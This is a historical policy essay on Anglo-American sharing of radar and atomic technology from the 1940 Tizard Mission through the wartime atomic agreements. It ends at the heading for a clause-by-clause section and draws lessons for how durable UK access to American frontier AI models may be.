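# US–UK technology sharing from the Tizard Mission to the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, and what it suggests for frontier AI

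## What was shared between 1940 and 1958, and the terms needed to discuss it

Between 1940 and 1958 the United Kingdom and the United States shared, withheld and then shared again closely guarded military technology. Britain gave its radar secrets to the United States in 1940, while the Americans were still neutral. British scientists later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1946 the US Congress barred most atomic exchange with foreign countries, including Britain, and full cooperation on weapons resumed only with a treaty in 1958.

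The episode bears on how long sharing lasts, and who sets the terms, when one partner depends on another for a decisive technology. Britain now faces a version of this question with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies make most of the leading models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests some of them.

The dates below for the atomic agreements up to 1948 come from Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department's adviser on the subject. The dates for the 1957 declaration and the 1958 treaty come from the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), a briefing for US legislators.

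- September 1940: a British mission under the scientist Sir Henry Tizard begins formal talks in Washington and discloses British radar work.
- August 1943: President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement on joint atomic work.
- September 1944: the two leaders agree at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, to go on collaborating after the defeat of Japan.
- November 1945: their successors, Truman and Attlee, sign a memorandum of intent with the Canadian prime minister.
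- August 1946: Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor.
- January 1948: American, British and Canadian officials agree the modus vivendi, which replaces the Quebec Agreement.
- October 1952: Britain tests its first atomic bomb.
- 1954: Congress passes a new Atomic Energy Act.
- June 1955: the two governments sign a limited agreement on atomic information for defence.
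- October 1957: President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan issue the Declaration of Common Purpose.
- November 1957: Britain carries out its first fully successful hydrogen bomb test.
- July 1958: Congress amends the 1954 Act, and the two governments sign the Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA).

Britain came to depend more on American technology over these years. In 1940 it had a radar transmitter that American laboratories lacked, but it badly needed American factories. By 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the plants that made them, while Britain had scientists who had worked on parts of the project.

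### The two technologies in outline

A radar set sends out short bursts of radio waves and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so an echo that returns after a ten-thousandth of a second comes from an object 15 kilometres away. Range depends heavily on the transmitter's power, because only a minute fraction of what it sends comes back. A shorter wavelength gives a narrower beam from an antenna of the same size. Britain's coastal stations of 1939 worked at 10 to 13 metres and, as Redhead (2001) describes in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron*, could detect an aircraft at 15,000 feet out to about 150 miles. Airborne sets used 1.5 metres, but their broad beams also hit the ground, and the ground's echo hid the target's weaker one. British radar scientists wanted about 10 centimetres, but none of their transmitting valves gave enough power at that wavelength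 until the cavity magnetron. In this valve, a magnetic field bends a stream of electrons into a circle past hollows cut in a copper block. The hollows resonate at a wavelength set largely by their size, somewhat as a bottle sounds when someone blows across its neck. John Randall and Henry Boot at Birmingham University got 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres from their first working model in February 1940. It was a bench device with sealing wax at the joints and a pump running all the time. Engineers at Britain's General Electric Company in Wembley then turned it into what the IET, the British engineering institution, calls a "high-power, pulsed, sealed valve", and by August their improved version gave a peak of about 10 kilowatts.

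An atomic bomb programme needs fissile material, design knowledge and industrial plant. Fissile material is a substance whose atoms split and release neutrons that split further atoms, quickly enough to explode. In practice this means plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. American law classes both as special nuclear material, a term Kerr and Nikitin (2026) define in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so engineers have to enrich it, and they have to make plutonium in reactors. Design knowledge covers how much material a bomb needs, in what shape, and how to bring it together before it blows itself apart. The plant that enriches uranium or produces plutonium took most of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. A few physicists can carry a bomb design across the Atlantic in their heads, but sharing plant technology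 means sharing drawings and operating experience, and the two governments fell out over this. In Arneson's account, Truman held after the war that he had promised cooperation in basic science and had never undertaken to supply designs for a plutonium plant.

### Four different things called sharing

The word "sharing" covers at least four acts, and they differ most in what the recipient still has on the day the sharing stops.

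One kind of sharing is disclosing knowledge, as the Tizard Mission did in 1940. It carried blueprints and prototypes to North America in the hope of help with the war, as Evanson writes in *The Tizard Mission*, and the prototypes were useful chiefly because American engineers could copy them. A smaller case from 1941 involved only an idea. John Sayers at Birmingham found that connecting alternate segments of a magnetron made it far more efficient. Redhead gives efficiencies of 12% without the connections and 55% with them at the same magnetic field. Mark Oliphant, who led the Birmingham group and was in the United States at the time, told the Americans and Canadians, and they immediately applied the change to every magnetron they had in production. The owner of an idea cannot take it back after sharing it. It can stop sharing new ones, and the recipient then falls behind as fast as the field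 advances. Secrecy may also protect an idea less than its owner thinks, because others can develop it independently. Redhead traces earlier cavity magnetrons to the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, though the Birmingham design made high power practical. Some of what Britain gave away in 1940 was therefore a head start.

In joint development, people from both countries work on one project. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* notes that British scientists contributed to the first atomic weapons in this way. Each country gains what its own staff learn, which depends on which parts of the work managers open to them. The Quebec Agreement, for example, provided for full exchange in scientific research but only case-by-case arrangements for large plants, so a partner could know the physics thoroughly without knowing how to run a plant.

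Supplying finished equipment gives the recipient a capability without the means to reproduce it. After signing the MDA, the United States transferred a nuclear propulsion plant, with its fuel, for a British submarine. Equipment keeps working after a cutoff for as long as the spare parts, fuel and expertise last.

Permission to use or test something that the owner keeps is the easiest form of sharing to withdraw. From 1962 to 1991 Britain exploded 24 nuclear devices underground at the American test site in Nevada. It kept the data but needed American consent for each further test there. Pre-deployment access, by which an AI developer lets an outside body test a model before its public release, is also this kind of permission, because the developer normally keeps the model on its own computers.

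One agreement can cover several of these on different terms. A British minister told the House of Lords that the MDA "is open-ended and does not require renewal" (Hansard, 1995). That was true of the agreement as a whole and of its provisions on information, but the provisions on transferring certain equipment and materials had an expiry date. The two governments removed that date only with the amendment that President Biden sent to Congress (*Amendment to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, 2024). Saying that Britain and America "share nuclear technology" would have hidden this difference.

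### Durability and asymmetry

Durability here means whether cooperation survives a change of leader, a scandal, a new law, or the loss of one side's usefulness. An arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a town might lend its neighbour a snowplough every winter under an informal agreement between their mayors, while the neighbour sells it cheap road salt. The loan is durable if it continues after one mayor loses an election, a newspaper reports that a borrowed driver has been selling the diesel, the county tightens its rules on lending equipment, and the salt runs out. Leverage is something one side can withhold that the other wants, such as the neighbour's salt.

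Asymmetry is inequality between the partners in three things: capability, legal control over the technology, and how much each would lose if the arrangement ended. Suppose a bakery buys all its flour from one mill, which sells the bakery 2% of its output. The mill could learn to bake sooner than the bakery could build a mill, and the contract lets the mill forbid the bakery to resell the flour. If a quarrel ended the trade, the bakery would have no bread to sell within a week, while the mill would have to find another small customer. One of these inequalities can change without the others. If the bakery had six months of flour in store, the mill would have the same advantages in capability and legal control, but the bakery could withstand a much longer quarrel.

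The MDA has lasted through every change of president and prime minister since Eisenhower and Macmillan, even though the partnership is unequal. According to *Making the U.S.-UK Special Relationship Fit for Purpose*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Britain buys the aeroshells for its warheads from the United States and relies on the American company Lockheed Martin to maintain its Trident missile system. The Institute for Government, a British research body, describes the country as "quite dependent on US support at times". In 1945 the gap was arguably narrower, since Britain had just spent two years inside the Manhattan Project and had a say over uranium supplies, yet the cooperation collapsed within a year. Something other than equality must explain why the later arrangement lasted, and one candidate is the legal form of the promise to cooperate.

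### Who can bind the United States

In American law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements are instead executive agreements, binding commitments that a president makes without that consent. Some of these rest on an act of Congress or an earlier treaty. Others, called sole executive agreements, rest only on the president's own constitutional powers. Roosevelt's wartime promises to Churchill on atomic work were of this type, and he made them in secret.

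A sole executive agreement is the weakest binding form of agreement. Courts have held that it gives way to a conflicting federal statute on subjects the Constitution expressly assigns to Congress. Mulligan notes that a president may still prevail on matters that belong to the office alone, such as recognising a foreign government, or where Congress has long acquiesced in the practice, as with settling financial claims against other states. There was no such history of acquiescence on atomic information. After the 1946 Act the executive branch worked within the statute, and the modus vivendi of 1948 allowed cooperation only as far as each country's laws permitted.

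A treaty would have been safer for Britain, but Congress could still have overridden it by passing an ordinary law, because American courts apply whichever is later when a treaty and a statute have equal rank. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes that an override puts the United States in breach of its obligation to the other country, so courts try hard to read the two texts as compatible. The ally could protest a breach, but the breach would not oblige an American official to hand over documents that a statute forbids him to release.

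Congress has also created a middle course for nuclear agreements, in which the president negotiates and Congress has a fixed period to object. Under the present rules, given in the House Manual's *Atomic Energy Act Provisions on Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, the president must send Congress the text of a military nuclear agreement with a written finding that it will promote the common defence and security and pose no unreasonable risk to them. Committees on foreign affairs and the armed services then examine it for 60 days of continuous session, after which it can take effect unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both houses. The MDA is a treaty in international law, but in American law it followed this procedure and never needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The amendment that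 Biden submitted on 29 July 2024 did the same and entered into force on 14 November.

Congressional review changes the politics of a later cutoff, because members who let an agreement through know that it exists and have had the chance to stop it. In 1946, by the Institute for Government's account, neither Congress nor Truman knew how closely Britain had been involved in the American project. Review does not create a duty to deliver, however. Kerr and Nikitin note that civil nuclear agreements authorise cooperation but do not guarantee it, and that each export of material or equipment still needs its own licence or other authorisation.

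## Disclosure without conditions: the Tizard Mission and radar, 1940

The radar exchange of 1940 was arranged with very little paperwork. Lord Lothian, the British ambassador in Washington, offered Britain's secrets in a diplomatic note, and the State Department accepted by letter three weeks later. Lothian asked for no commitment in return, although British officials had spent much of the previous year trying to get one.

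### From trading secrets to giving them away

Those officials had asked repeatedly for the Norden bombsight, an American device for dropping bombs accurately from high altitude. The heads of the US Army and Navy refused each time, according to *The First Americans* (Sherman, 2016). Britain also offered ASDIC, its submarine-detection equipment, but the exchange fell through when London learned that the naval technology offered in return either lagged behind its own or could not legally go to a foreign military. *Courting a Reluctant Ally* (Florence, 2004), a study of the two navies' intelligence relations, finds little evidence that Washington gave much in this period beyond reports of Japanese naval movements.

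Bargaining over secrets is awkward because a government cannot judge what a secret is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has no need to offer anything in return. In 1940, each side also thought itself ahead. The director of the US Naval Research Laboratory expected to gain little from British visitors, while Churchill thought British technology was better than anything the Americans had.

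Archibald Hill, a scientist whom the British government had sent to the United States in March 1940, suggested a way round this. He proposed simply giving the Americans Britain's technical secrets, radar above all, to win goodwill and to draw on American factories. Lothian passed the idea to London, where officials argued over it for weeks. Tizard pressed for it, as did Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, who thought his colleagues exaggerated the risk of leaks in America. Churchill was among the opponents and particularly disliked giving secrets away with no expectation of a return.

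The fall of France in June shifted the argument. The British army had left most of its heavy equipment at Dunkirk. *Studies of Overseas Supply* (Hall and Wrigley, 1956), a volume of the British official history, explains that the government had planned to rely mainly on its own factories because it could not pay for many American weapons. After Dunkirk it gradually gave up self-sufficiency. On 30 June Churchill let the mission go ahead, provided that officials first told him which secrets they would share.

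In a note that reached Roosevelt on 8 July, Lothian wrote that his government did not want to make the proposal "the subject of a bargain of any description". Britain would give full details of any equipment that interested the Americans and hoped they would reciprocate. He then asked for what Britain wanted most, permission to use "the full resources of the radio industry" in the United States to get more power at very short wavelengths.

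Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Secretary of the Navy Frank Knox supported the proposal in cabinet, but they could not hand over the factories. In June Congress had passed the Walsh Amendment, which barred the sale of military equipment abroad unless the heads of the army and navy certified it as surplus. Stimson therefore insisted that both men approve anything the British wanted to buy.

Churchill nearly stopped the mission on 17 July. In a minute to General Ismay, his link with the chiefs of staff, he asked why his advisers were in such a hurry to give secrets to a country that gave so little back and was still far from entering the war. He also expected anything the Americans learned to reach Germany. Florence, following the historian David Zimmerman, thinks Churchill accepted the mission because of progress on another deal, in which Roosevelt was preparing to hand over fifty old destroyers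 in exchange for bases on British territory. On 25 July the War Cabinet ordered the armed services to list what they would hand over and told them disclosure must be full and open.

Tizard's terms of reference were to help the American forces "to reach the highest level of technical efficiency" and to collect information from the Americans. The terms expressly ruled out using British secrets as a bargaining point.

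### The mission in Washington

Tizard left on 14 August, met Roosevelt on the 26th and briefed the War Department on the 29th. Six colleagues followed by sea with a metal deed box. The British government had cleared 21 technologies for disclosure, including armour plating, self-sealing fuel tanks and gyroscopic gunsights, and the box also held early papers on the jet engine and the atomic bomb. In many sessions a scientist explained a device and then an officer, sometimes showing film of the fighting, described using it in battle, which the Americans had not done.

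The mission disclosed the cavity magnetron at a meeting in the Wardman Park Hotel with Alfred Loomis, a Wall Street banker who ran a private physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. *The Briefcase That Changed World War II*, by the Washington broadcaster WETA, dates the meeting to 19 September. Sherman gives 11 September and Florence about the 27th, but the 19th seems most likely because, according to WETA, the full team was not together in Washington until the 12th.

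According to Grant, in *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar*, the US Navy's representatives complained that their klystrons, the best short-wave valves they had, produced only 10 watts. Edward Bowen, one of the British radar scientists, then took a magnetron from his briefcase and told them it produced a thousand times as much. That figure was the power during each short pulse. The average power was much lower, but a pulsed radar detects the echo of each pulse. Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a thousandfold increase in power multiplies a radar's range by between five and six, other things being equal.

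Loomis passed the news to Stimson, his first cousin. Stimson wrote in his diary that the Americans were getting the chance to start "two years ahead" of where they had been.

### How the magnetron makes short waves

An ordinary valve fails at very short wavelengths because the signal reverses before electrons can cross from one electrode to another. A klystron avoids this by firing a straight beam of electrons past hollow metal resonators. The Birmingham group could not make such a beam dense enough for high power, so Randall and Boot kept the resonators and sent the electrons round in a circle instead.

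1. A heated rod, the cathode, stands in a hole in the middle of a copper block and gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls them towards the copper.
2. A magnet supplies a field parallel to the rod. It bends the electrons' paths so sharply that most would loop back before reaching the copper, and they drift round the rod as a cloud. Their drift speed is the strength of the electric field divided by that of the magnetic field.
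3. The cavities open on to this space through slots. When they resonate, the electric field across each slot swings back and forth about three billion times a second. Neighbouring cavities swing in opposite directions, so while one slot's field slows passing electrons, the next slot's field speeds them up.
4. An electron that passes a slot while the field opposes it gives up energy to the cavity. If it reaches the next slot exactly half a cycle later, every field has reversed, and it meets an opposing field again. It loses energy at slot after slot, spiralling outwards until it lands on the copper.
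5. An electron that is out of step gains energy and soon falls back on to the rod. The useful electrons stay in play much longer, so the cavities gain more energy than they lose. A small wire loop in one cavity carries the power out to the antenna.

The magnetron depends on the timing in step 4. With N cavities, the cloud must turn through 1/N of a circle in half a cycle, so it must make 2f/N turns a second, where f is the frequency. At a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres, f is about 3.06 billion cycles a second, so the cloud in an eight-cavity magnetron must circle about 765 million times a second. The designer sets that rate by matching the voltage to the magnet. Eric Megaw, the magnetron specialist at GEC's Wembley laboratories, explained the principle in a 1946 paper, reprinted in Ciardiello's *The Development of the British Cavity Magnetron*.

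The 10-centimetre wavelength mattered most in aircraft, which have little room for an antenna. The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A dish 90 centimetres across therefore gives a beam about 6 degrees wide at 10 centimetres, whereas a set using a 1.5-metre wavelength would need an antenna more than 13 metres across to match it. A beam that narrow could avoid the ground echo, which in older sets hid any target further away than the aircraft's height. It could also scan the land below. Griffiths (2019), in *The History Column*, notes that crews got a map-like picture that let them navigate and bomb through cloud.

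### Whose invention Britain gave away

The valve in Bowen's briefcase differed a good deal from the one Randall and Boot had switched on in February. GEC first made a sealed copy of the Birmingham design, the E1188, while Megaw worked on his own version, the E1189. The table compares the two, using figures from Ciardiello and, for the weight of the larger magnet, Grant.

| | E1188 (Birmingham design) | E1189 (type taken to America) |
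|---|---|---|
| Cavities | Six | Eight |
| Operation | Continuous | Short pulses |
| Output | 400 watts | 15 kilowatts in each pulse |
| Cathode | Tungsten filament | Oxide-coated, separately heated |
| Cooling | Water | Air |
| Gap between magnet poles | 70 mm | 37.5 mm |
| Magnet weight | About 50 lb | About 6 lb |

The magnet's weight determined whether a radar set could be carried in an aircraft. Megaw narrowed the valve so that a small permanent magnet could work across it, and he increased the number of cavities from six to eight to keep the valve efficient in the weaker field.

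The oxide-coated cathode came from France. Henri Gutton had used one in a magnetron in Paris, and in May 1940, weeks before the French defeat, his colleague Maurice Ponte brought two samples to Wembley. Megaw wrote that combining this cathode with the Birmingham resonator, in a valve designed for a small magnet, raised pulse power and working life at least tenfold. Britain was therefore sharing technology it had partly received from another ally under similar pressure.

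Some magnetrons built earlier abroad were nearly as powerful as the Birmingham one, or more powerful. Grant reports that a Japanese engineer, Nakajima, had an eight-cavity magnetron giving 500 watts at 10 centimetres in April 1939. In the Soviet Union, Alekseev and Malairov built one that gave 300 watts at 9 centimetres and published it in 1940. Engineers at the German firm Telefunken knew of the Soviet design, but in February 1940 Hermann Göring ordered German radar work to concentrate on longer wavelengths. On Grant's account, only Britain had a compact pulsed magnetron of 10 kilowatts that a factory could readily make. Florence estimates that this put Britain months or even years ahead of the Americans.

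### What American industry did with it

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories in Whippany, New Jersey, powered the valve on 6 October and measured pulses of 15 kilowatts. They then X-rayed it and found eight cavities, although the British drawings showed six. Bowen telephoned Megaw, who seemed puzzled too. According to Ciardiello, GEC had approved the eight-cavity version only the day before Bowen collected the valve, and the six-cavity drawings went into the folder. Bell copied the sample, but would have built an older model if the mission had brought only the drawings.

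Bell made its first copies within weeks. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, built about sixty more in 1941 and opened a plant in Chicago with money from the US Navy. At first workers drilled the cavities out of a solid copper block. Percy Spencer at the American company Raytheon found that he could stamp thin copper discs to the right shape, stack them and braze them together in a furnace. Raytheon eventually made 2,400 magnetrons a day, more than the roughly 2,000 E1189s that GEC and another British firm, BTH, made in the whole of 1941.

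Rough production figures suggest that most Allied magnetrons came from American factories. Westholme, the publisher of Stephen Phelps's book on the mission, credits Bell with more than a million by the end of the war, and Grant gives about 250,000 delivered for British use by 1945. The Bell figure is a round number from a blurb, and the British total may include American-made magnetrons. The figures also do not show who built the finished radar sets.

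By mid-October, Loomis had arranged for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to house a new laboratory for microwave radar. The founders called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. On 7 February 1941, less than five months after the meeting at the Wardman Park, its staff used a radar set on the roof to detect an aircraft two miles away. In March they flew a set in a bomber, with Bowen on board, and detected ships at ten miles and a submarine at four. According to Brittain's *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (1985), the laboratory put its magnetrons into more than 100 radar systems during the war, and the United States invested over $2 billion in developing and producing radar.

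### What Britain got back, and what each side withheld

The US Navy quickly became more open with the British. On 16 September its intelligence chief was still forbidding American civilian scientists to discuss any naval device under development with them. On 28 September Knox cancelled all restrictions on giving Britain technical information, except those on the Norden bombsight and the antenna mine. In October the navy let British observers join its fleet.

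Britain badly wanted the Norden bombsight. In a note of 26 June, *Norden Bomb Sight* (1940), British officials claimed to have developed a sight as good or better, but production was disappointingly slow. They asked for some Nordens, or failing that, just the stabilising element. They also suspected that the Germans already had the drawings, in which case secrecy was hurting only Britain. Roosevelt apologised to Tizard but would not release the sight without proof that Germany had something similar. Tizard asked for its outside dimensions, so that British bombers would have room for it if Roosevelt relented.

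Britain also held back its work on the German Enigma machine, whose messages its codebreakers at Bletchley Park were beginning to read. At the end of August, the US Army's representative in London proposed exchanging codebreaking results, and the British responded cautiously. Alastair Denniston, who ran Bletchley Park, argued in November against handing over progress on German and Italian codes "unreservedly". Sherman writes that London agreed to discuss Enigma only after an American team arrived early in 1941 with a replica of the machine that enciphered Japan's diplomatic messages. Two differences from radar probably explain the caution. German commanders who heard that Britain was reading Enigma could have changed their ciphers and quickly ended the advantage, whereas the magnetron would still work in British aircraft even if Germany captured one. Britain also did not yet think it needed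 American factories to break codes.

### A gift or a purchase

Evanson describes the secrets as going to America in return for industrial resources. Much evidence supports that reading. Hill wanted American factories from the start, and Lothian named the radio industry in the same note in which he disclaimed a bargain. Some US Navy officers suspected a ploy to gain access to American industry, and they were at least partly right.

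A purchaser, though, normally gets a promise or withholds payment until the goods arrive. Britain did neither, and once Bell had the magnetron there was nothing left to withhold. Zimmerman (1996), in *Top Secret Exchange*, argues that British generosity overwhelmed the Americans and led them to reciprocate. Florence largely agrees, and the timing of Knox's order fits. But the Americans also had other reasons to cooperate. Roosevelt's envoy William Donovan had returned from London in August convinced that Britain would hold out, and the two governments had settled the destroyer deal in early September. Knox's own reason for sharing was that the United States would benefit in procurement and from seeing its equipment tested in combat. The disclosure probably brought the technical exchange forward, especially with the navy, without being the main reason American supplies reached Britain.

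In December 1940 a committee of the three British supply ministers put conditions on further disclosure. Departments were to hand over the details of any item Britain wanted made in America. For other items, how much they shared was to depend on how the Americans were behaving over supplies at the time. After Roosevelt's Lend-Lease Bill, under which the United States would supply its allies without immediate payment, went to Congress the next month, the ministers dropped nearly every restriction. Hall and Wrigley record only two that remained, on imminent operations and on immature devices or ideas.

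I would call this an investment, since Britain gave up control of its secrets expecting a return but with no guarantee of one. A return was likely for reasons specific to 1940. The Americans could use the magnetron only by building it, and a factory making magnetrons for the US Navy could make them for Britain too. Both governments also feared the same enemy. Over the war, the United States supplied about 21% of the British Commonwealth's munitions, most of it under Lend-Lease. That return depended on Congress continuing to think that a British victory served American interests.

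### British leadership afterwards

Britain could still make and improve the magnetron after giving it away. Megaw's group and its partners raised pulse power at 10 centimetres a hundredfold between June and December 1940. In March 1941 HMS *Orchis*, a small escort ship, began trials with a British magnetron radar that could track a surfaced submarine at 4,000 yards. The first centimetre-wave radars in aircraft used British valves, and H2S, the main British bombing radar, stayed in service until 1993. Britain did lose its lead in scale. By the end of the war no British firm or laboratory came close to Raytheon's output or MIT's range of projects.

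The patent earned its owners little compared with the money spent on radar. Randall, Boot and a colleague named Wright held British patent 588,185, dated 22 August 1940, the day Tizard reached Washington. Grant points out that its drawings include details of the later GEC designs, yet it does not name Megaw as an inventor. In 1949 the Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors, which paid people whose work the British government had used, awarded £36,000 for the work of Randall, Boot and Sayers.

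## Promises between leaders: the atomic agreements of 1941 to 1945

In 1941 Britain led the United States in research on an atomic bomb, much as it had led in radar a year earlier. British scientists told the Americans most of what they had found. When Roosevelt then suggested a joint project, Churchill took two months to send a cool reply. By mid-1942 he badly wanted a partnership, but the Americans hardly needed one any more. For the rest of the war, British access to the project depended largely on what Roosevelt was willing to promise Churchill in person.

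### The physics and the MAUD report

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. An atom of uranium-235 releases two or three neutrons when it splits, but in a small lump most of them escape without hitting another atom. As a lump gets bigger, its volume grows faster than its surface, so above a certain size, the critical mass, each split causes on average more than one further split. If the number of splits doubled each time, about 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram, in roughly a millionth of a second.

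According to Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, scientists had until then assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium. Frisch and Peierls estimated about a kilogram. That was much too low, and by December 1942 the Americans were estimating a critical mass of about 15 kilograms, and 25 for an efficient bomb, but an aircraft could carry even the larger amounts. In a passage quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they also argued for building the bomb as a "counter-threat" to a German one, even if Britain never meant to attack with it.

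British law classed both men as enemy aliens, which kept them away from politicians. Mark Oliphant, their head of department, sent the paper to Tizard, who doubted that anything of military value would come of it. A committee under the physicist G. P. Thomson, code-named MAUD, nevertheless studied the question for a year. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, drafted its report in July 1941. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the report set out the steps to a uranium bomb, predicted that one might be ready by the end of 1943 and called for continued collaboration with the United States. By September Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted its advice, which made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. Churchill told Ismay that he was quite content with existing explosives but felt he should not "stand in the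 path of improvement".

### Roosevelt's offer of October 1941

The MAUD findings at first made little impression in Washington. Roosevelt's chief science advisers were Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. They thought it was time to ask whether the uranium work should continue. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, was so concerned with secrecy that he had not shared the findings with its members. Oliphant, visiting in August to consult about radar, went to one of the committee's meetings and told them himself. In September he briefed Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, and through him Robert Oppenheimer. Oliphant told Oppenheimer that he was writing as an individual, with no official authority.

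On 9 October, Bush and Vice President Wallace briefed Roosevelt on American and British research, as Bush later reminded the president in *Bush-FDR Letter* (1942). Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Churchill that they should correspond or talk, so that any larger efforts "may be coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill replied in December only that his advisers were considering the matter.

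Britain had good reason to be cautious. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him that whoever owned a plant for separating uranium-235 could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". He wanted Britain to have its own plant and would not press the Americans to build one. But Britain could not build one during the war, as its ministers accepted within a year.

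Lee counts the delay among Churchill's more serious errors in dealing with the Americans, because the offer might have led to a near-equal partnership. This may overrate the offer, which contained no terms, and American officials later narrowed firmer promises. But Britain never again had as much to contribute as it did that autumn.

### A dwindling asset

The American programme grew quickly. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences report agreed with the substance of the MAUD report, and the next month Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By the time Roosevelt replied to the Academy's report in January 1942, Bush had already appointed programme chiefs and an engineer to oversee pilot plants, according to the Nuclear Museum. In March, in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), the president told Bush to push for speed as well as development, and said he was willing to let the War Department take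 over the work if it could ensure "absolute secrecy". British scientists who visited early in 1942 found the Americans already ahead.

The British project, code-named Tube Alloys, lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot separation plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill in mid-1942 that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and that "unless we capitalise it quickly" the Americans would outstrip Britain. He, Cherwell and Wallace Akers, the director of Tube Alloys, now wanted to merge the British and American programmes.

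The value of Britain's knowledge to the Americans was roughly the time they would otherwise need to work it out themselves, and that time shrank every month. Uranium ore is a better bargaining asset because it is as useful to the buyer next year as it is now. Britain also could not easily add to its knowledge, because the next discoveries would come from plants it could not afford. Anderson therefore advised trading early, even on modest terms.

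In June 1942 Churchill suggested to Roosevelt in person that they pool all their atomic information and work as equals. Lee thinks Roosevelt was no longer interested, though she adds that he said he was willing to keep cooperating and that Churchill put great faith in this. The International Churchill Society (2013) writes that the two men agreed on unrestricted sharing but put nothing in writing. American officials could therefore be unaware of the policy, or pretend to be.

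### The Conant restrictions

In September 1942 the US Army put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Minutes in the National Security Archive show that by November, Americans were to discuss only one reactor process freely with the British. Everything else had to go through Conant on the American side and Akers on the British side.

Conant argued for restriction in a letter to Bush on 14 December. He wrote that allies presumably had only one reason to share military secrets, which was to help win the current war. He argued that Britain would not manufacture uranium-235 or plutonium during the war, so sharing information about manufacture could not help win it. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, adds that Conant and Bush suspected the British of seeking scientific and commercial advantage after the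 war.

A day later the Military Policy Committee, which ran the project, adopted his argument, much of it word for word, in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). The committee considered ending all exchange, allowing complete exchange, or giving the British only what they could use at once. It chose the third option and applied it field by field.

| Field | British work at the time | Proposed exchange |
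|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | None | None |
| Separation by gaseous diffusion | Own process well advanced, model plant due for testing in spring 1943 | Unrestricted, between the US firms building the plant and their British counterparts |
| Plutonium and heavy water | A research group moving to Canada | Scientific research only, no plant designs |
| Bomb design | Not given | None |

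The committee also estimated the effects of a complete break. British work on diffusion was helpful but "not vital". Canada might withhold its planned output of half a ton of heavy water a month, but American plants would be making about 2.5 tons a month by January 1944. The effect of losing Canadian uranium was harder to judge until engineers knew how much Colorado could supply. Overall, the committee expected some delay but no serious damage. This bears out Anderson's warning, since Roosevelt had made his offer only 14 months earlier.

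The British objected that exchange should cover plants and production as well as science. Britain had no full-scale plants partly because it was short of men and materials, and partly because it was relying on the United States to build them, which saved the alliance from paying for two sets. Leaving production to the United States helped the Americans, but under Conant's test it cost Britain the right to know about production.

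Roosevelt approved the policy at the end of December 1942. In January 1943, Conant's memorandum on interchange set out what the British would no longer receive.

### Getting the promise back

Churchill complained at once to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, at the Casablanca conference. On 23 January he telegraphed Anderson that he was getting personal assurances, but that it seemed better not to send instructions by telegraph (catalogue summary, Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Three weeks later he reminded Hopkins of his promise to put the matter right as soon as the president got home, and wrote that the War Department was asking to hear about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Churchill, 1943, *Hopkins Papers*).

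The State Department's *List of papers* for spring 1943 consists mostly of British reminders. Hopkins asked for details on 24 February, and Churchill sent two messages in reply. On 20 March Churchill pressed for an answer, and Hopkins promised one soon. In April the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, also asked, and Hopkins said that a message would come by the following Monday. On 25 May Hopkins brought Bush and Cherwell together in Washington to debate the issue. According to the editorial note in *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting* (Bush, 1943), Roosevelt apparently learned what they had said only on 24 June. He had probably discussed the same subject with Churchill on the evening of the meeting.

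In July 1943 Bush and Stimson, the secretary of war, were in London, where the Americans cleared up some major misunderstandings about British motives and the two sides drafted an agreement, according to Military Wiki's *Quebec Agreement*. Churchill argued to Bush on security grounds that Germany or Russia might win the race and use the weapon for blackmail, according to the history of the project by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement at Quebec on 19 August.

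Lee writes that Roosevelt restored collaboration in return for Churchill accepting an American commander for the Normandy landings. No such exchange appears in the agreement's text. The two sides had already drafted the agreement in London, so the bargain over Normandy may have helped to conclude it without being the reason for it.

### The Quebec Agreement clause by clause

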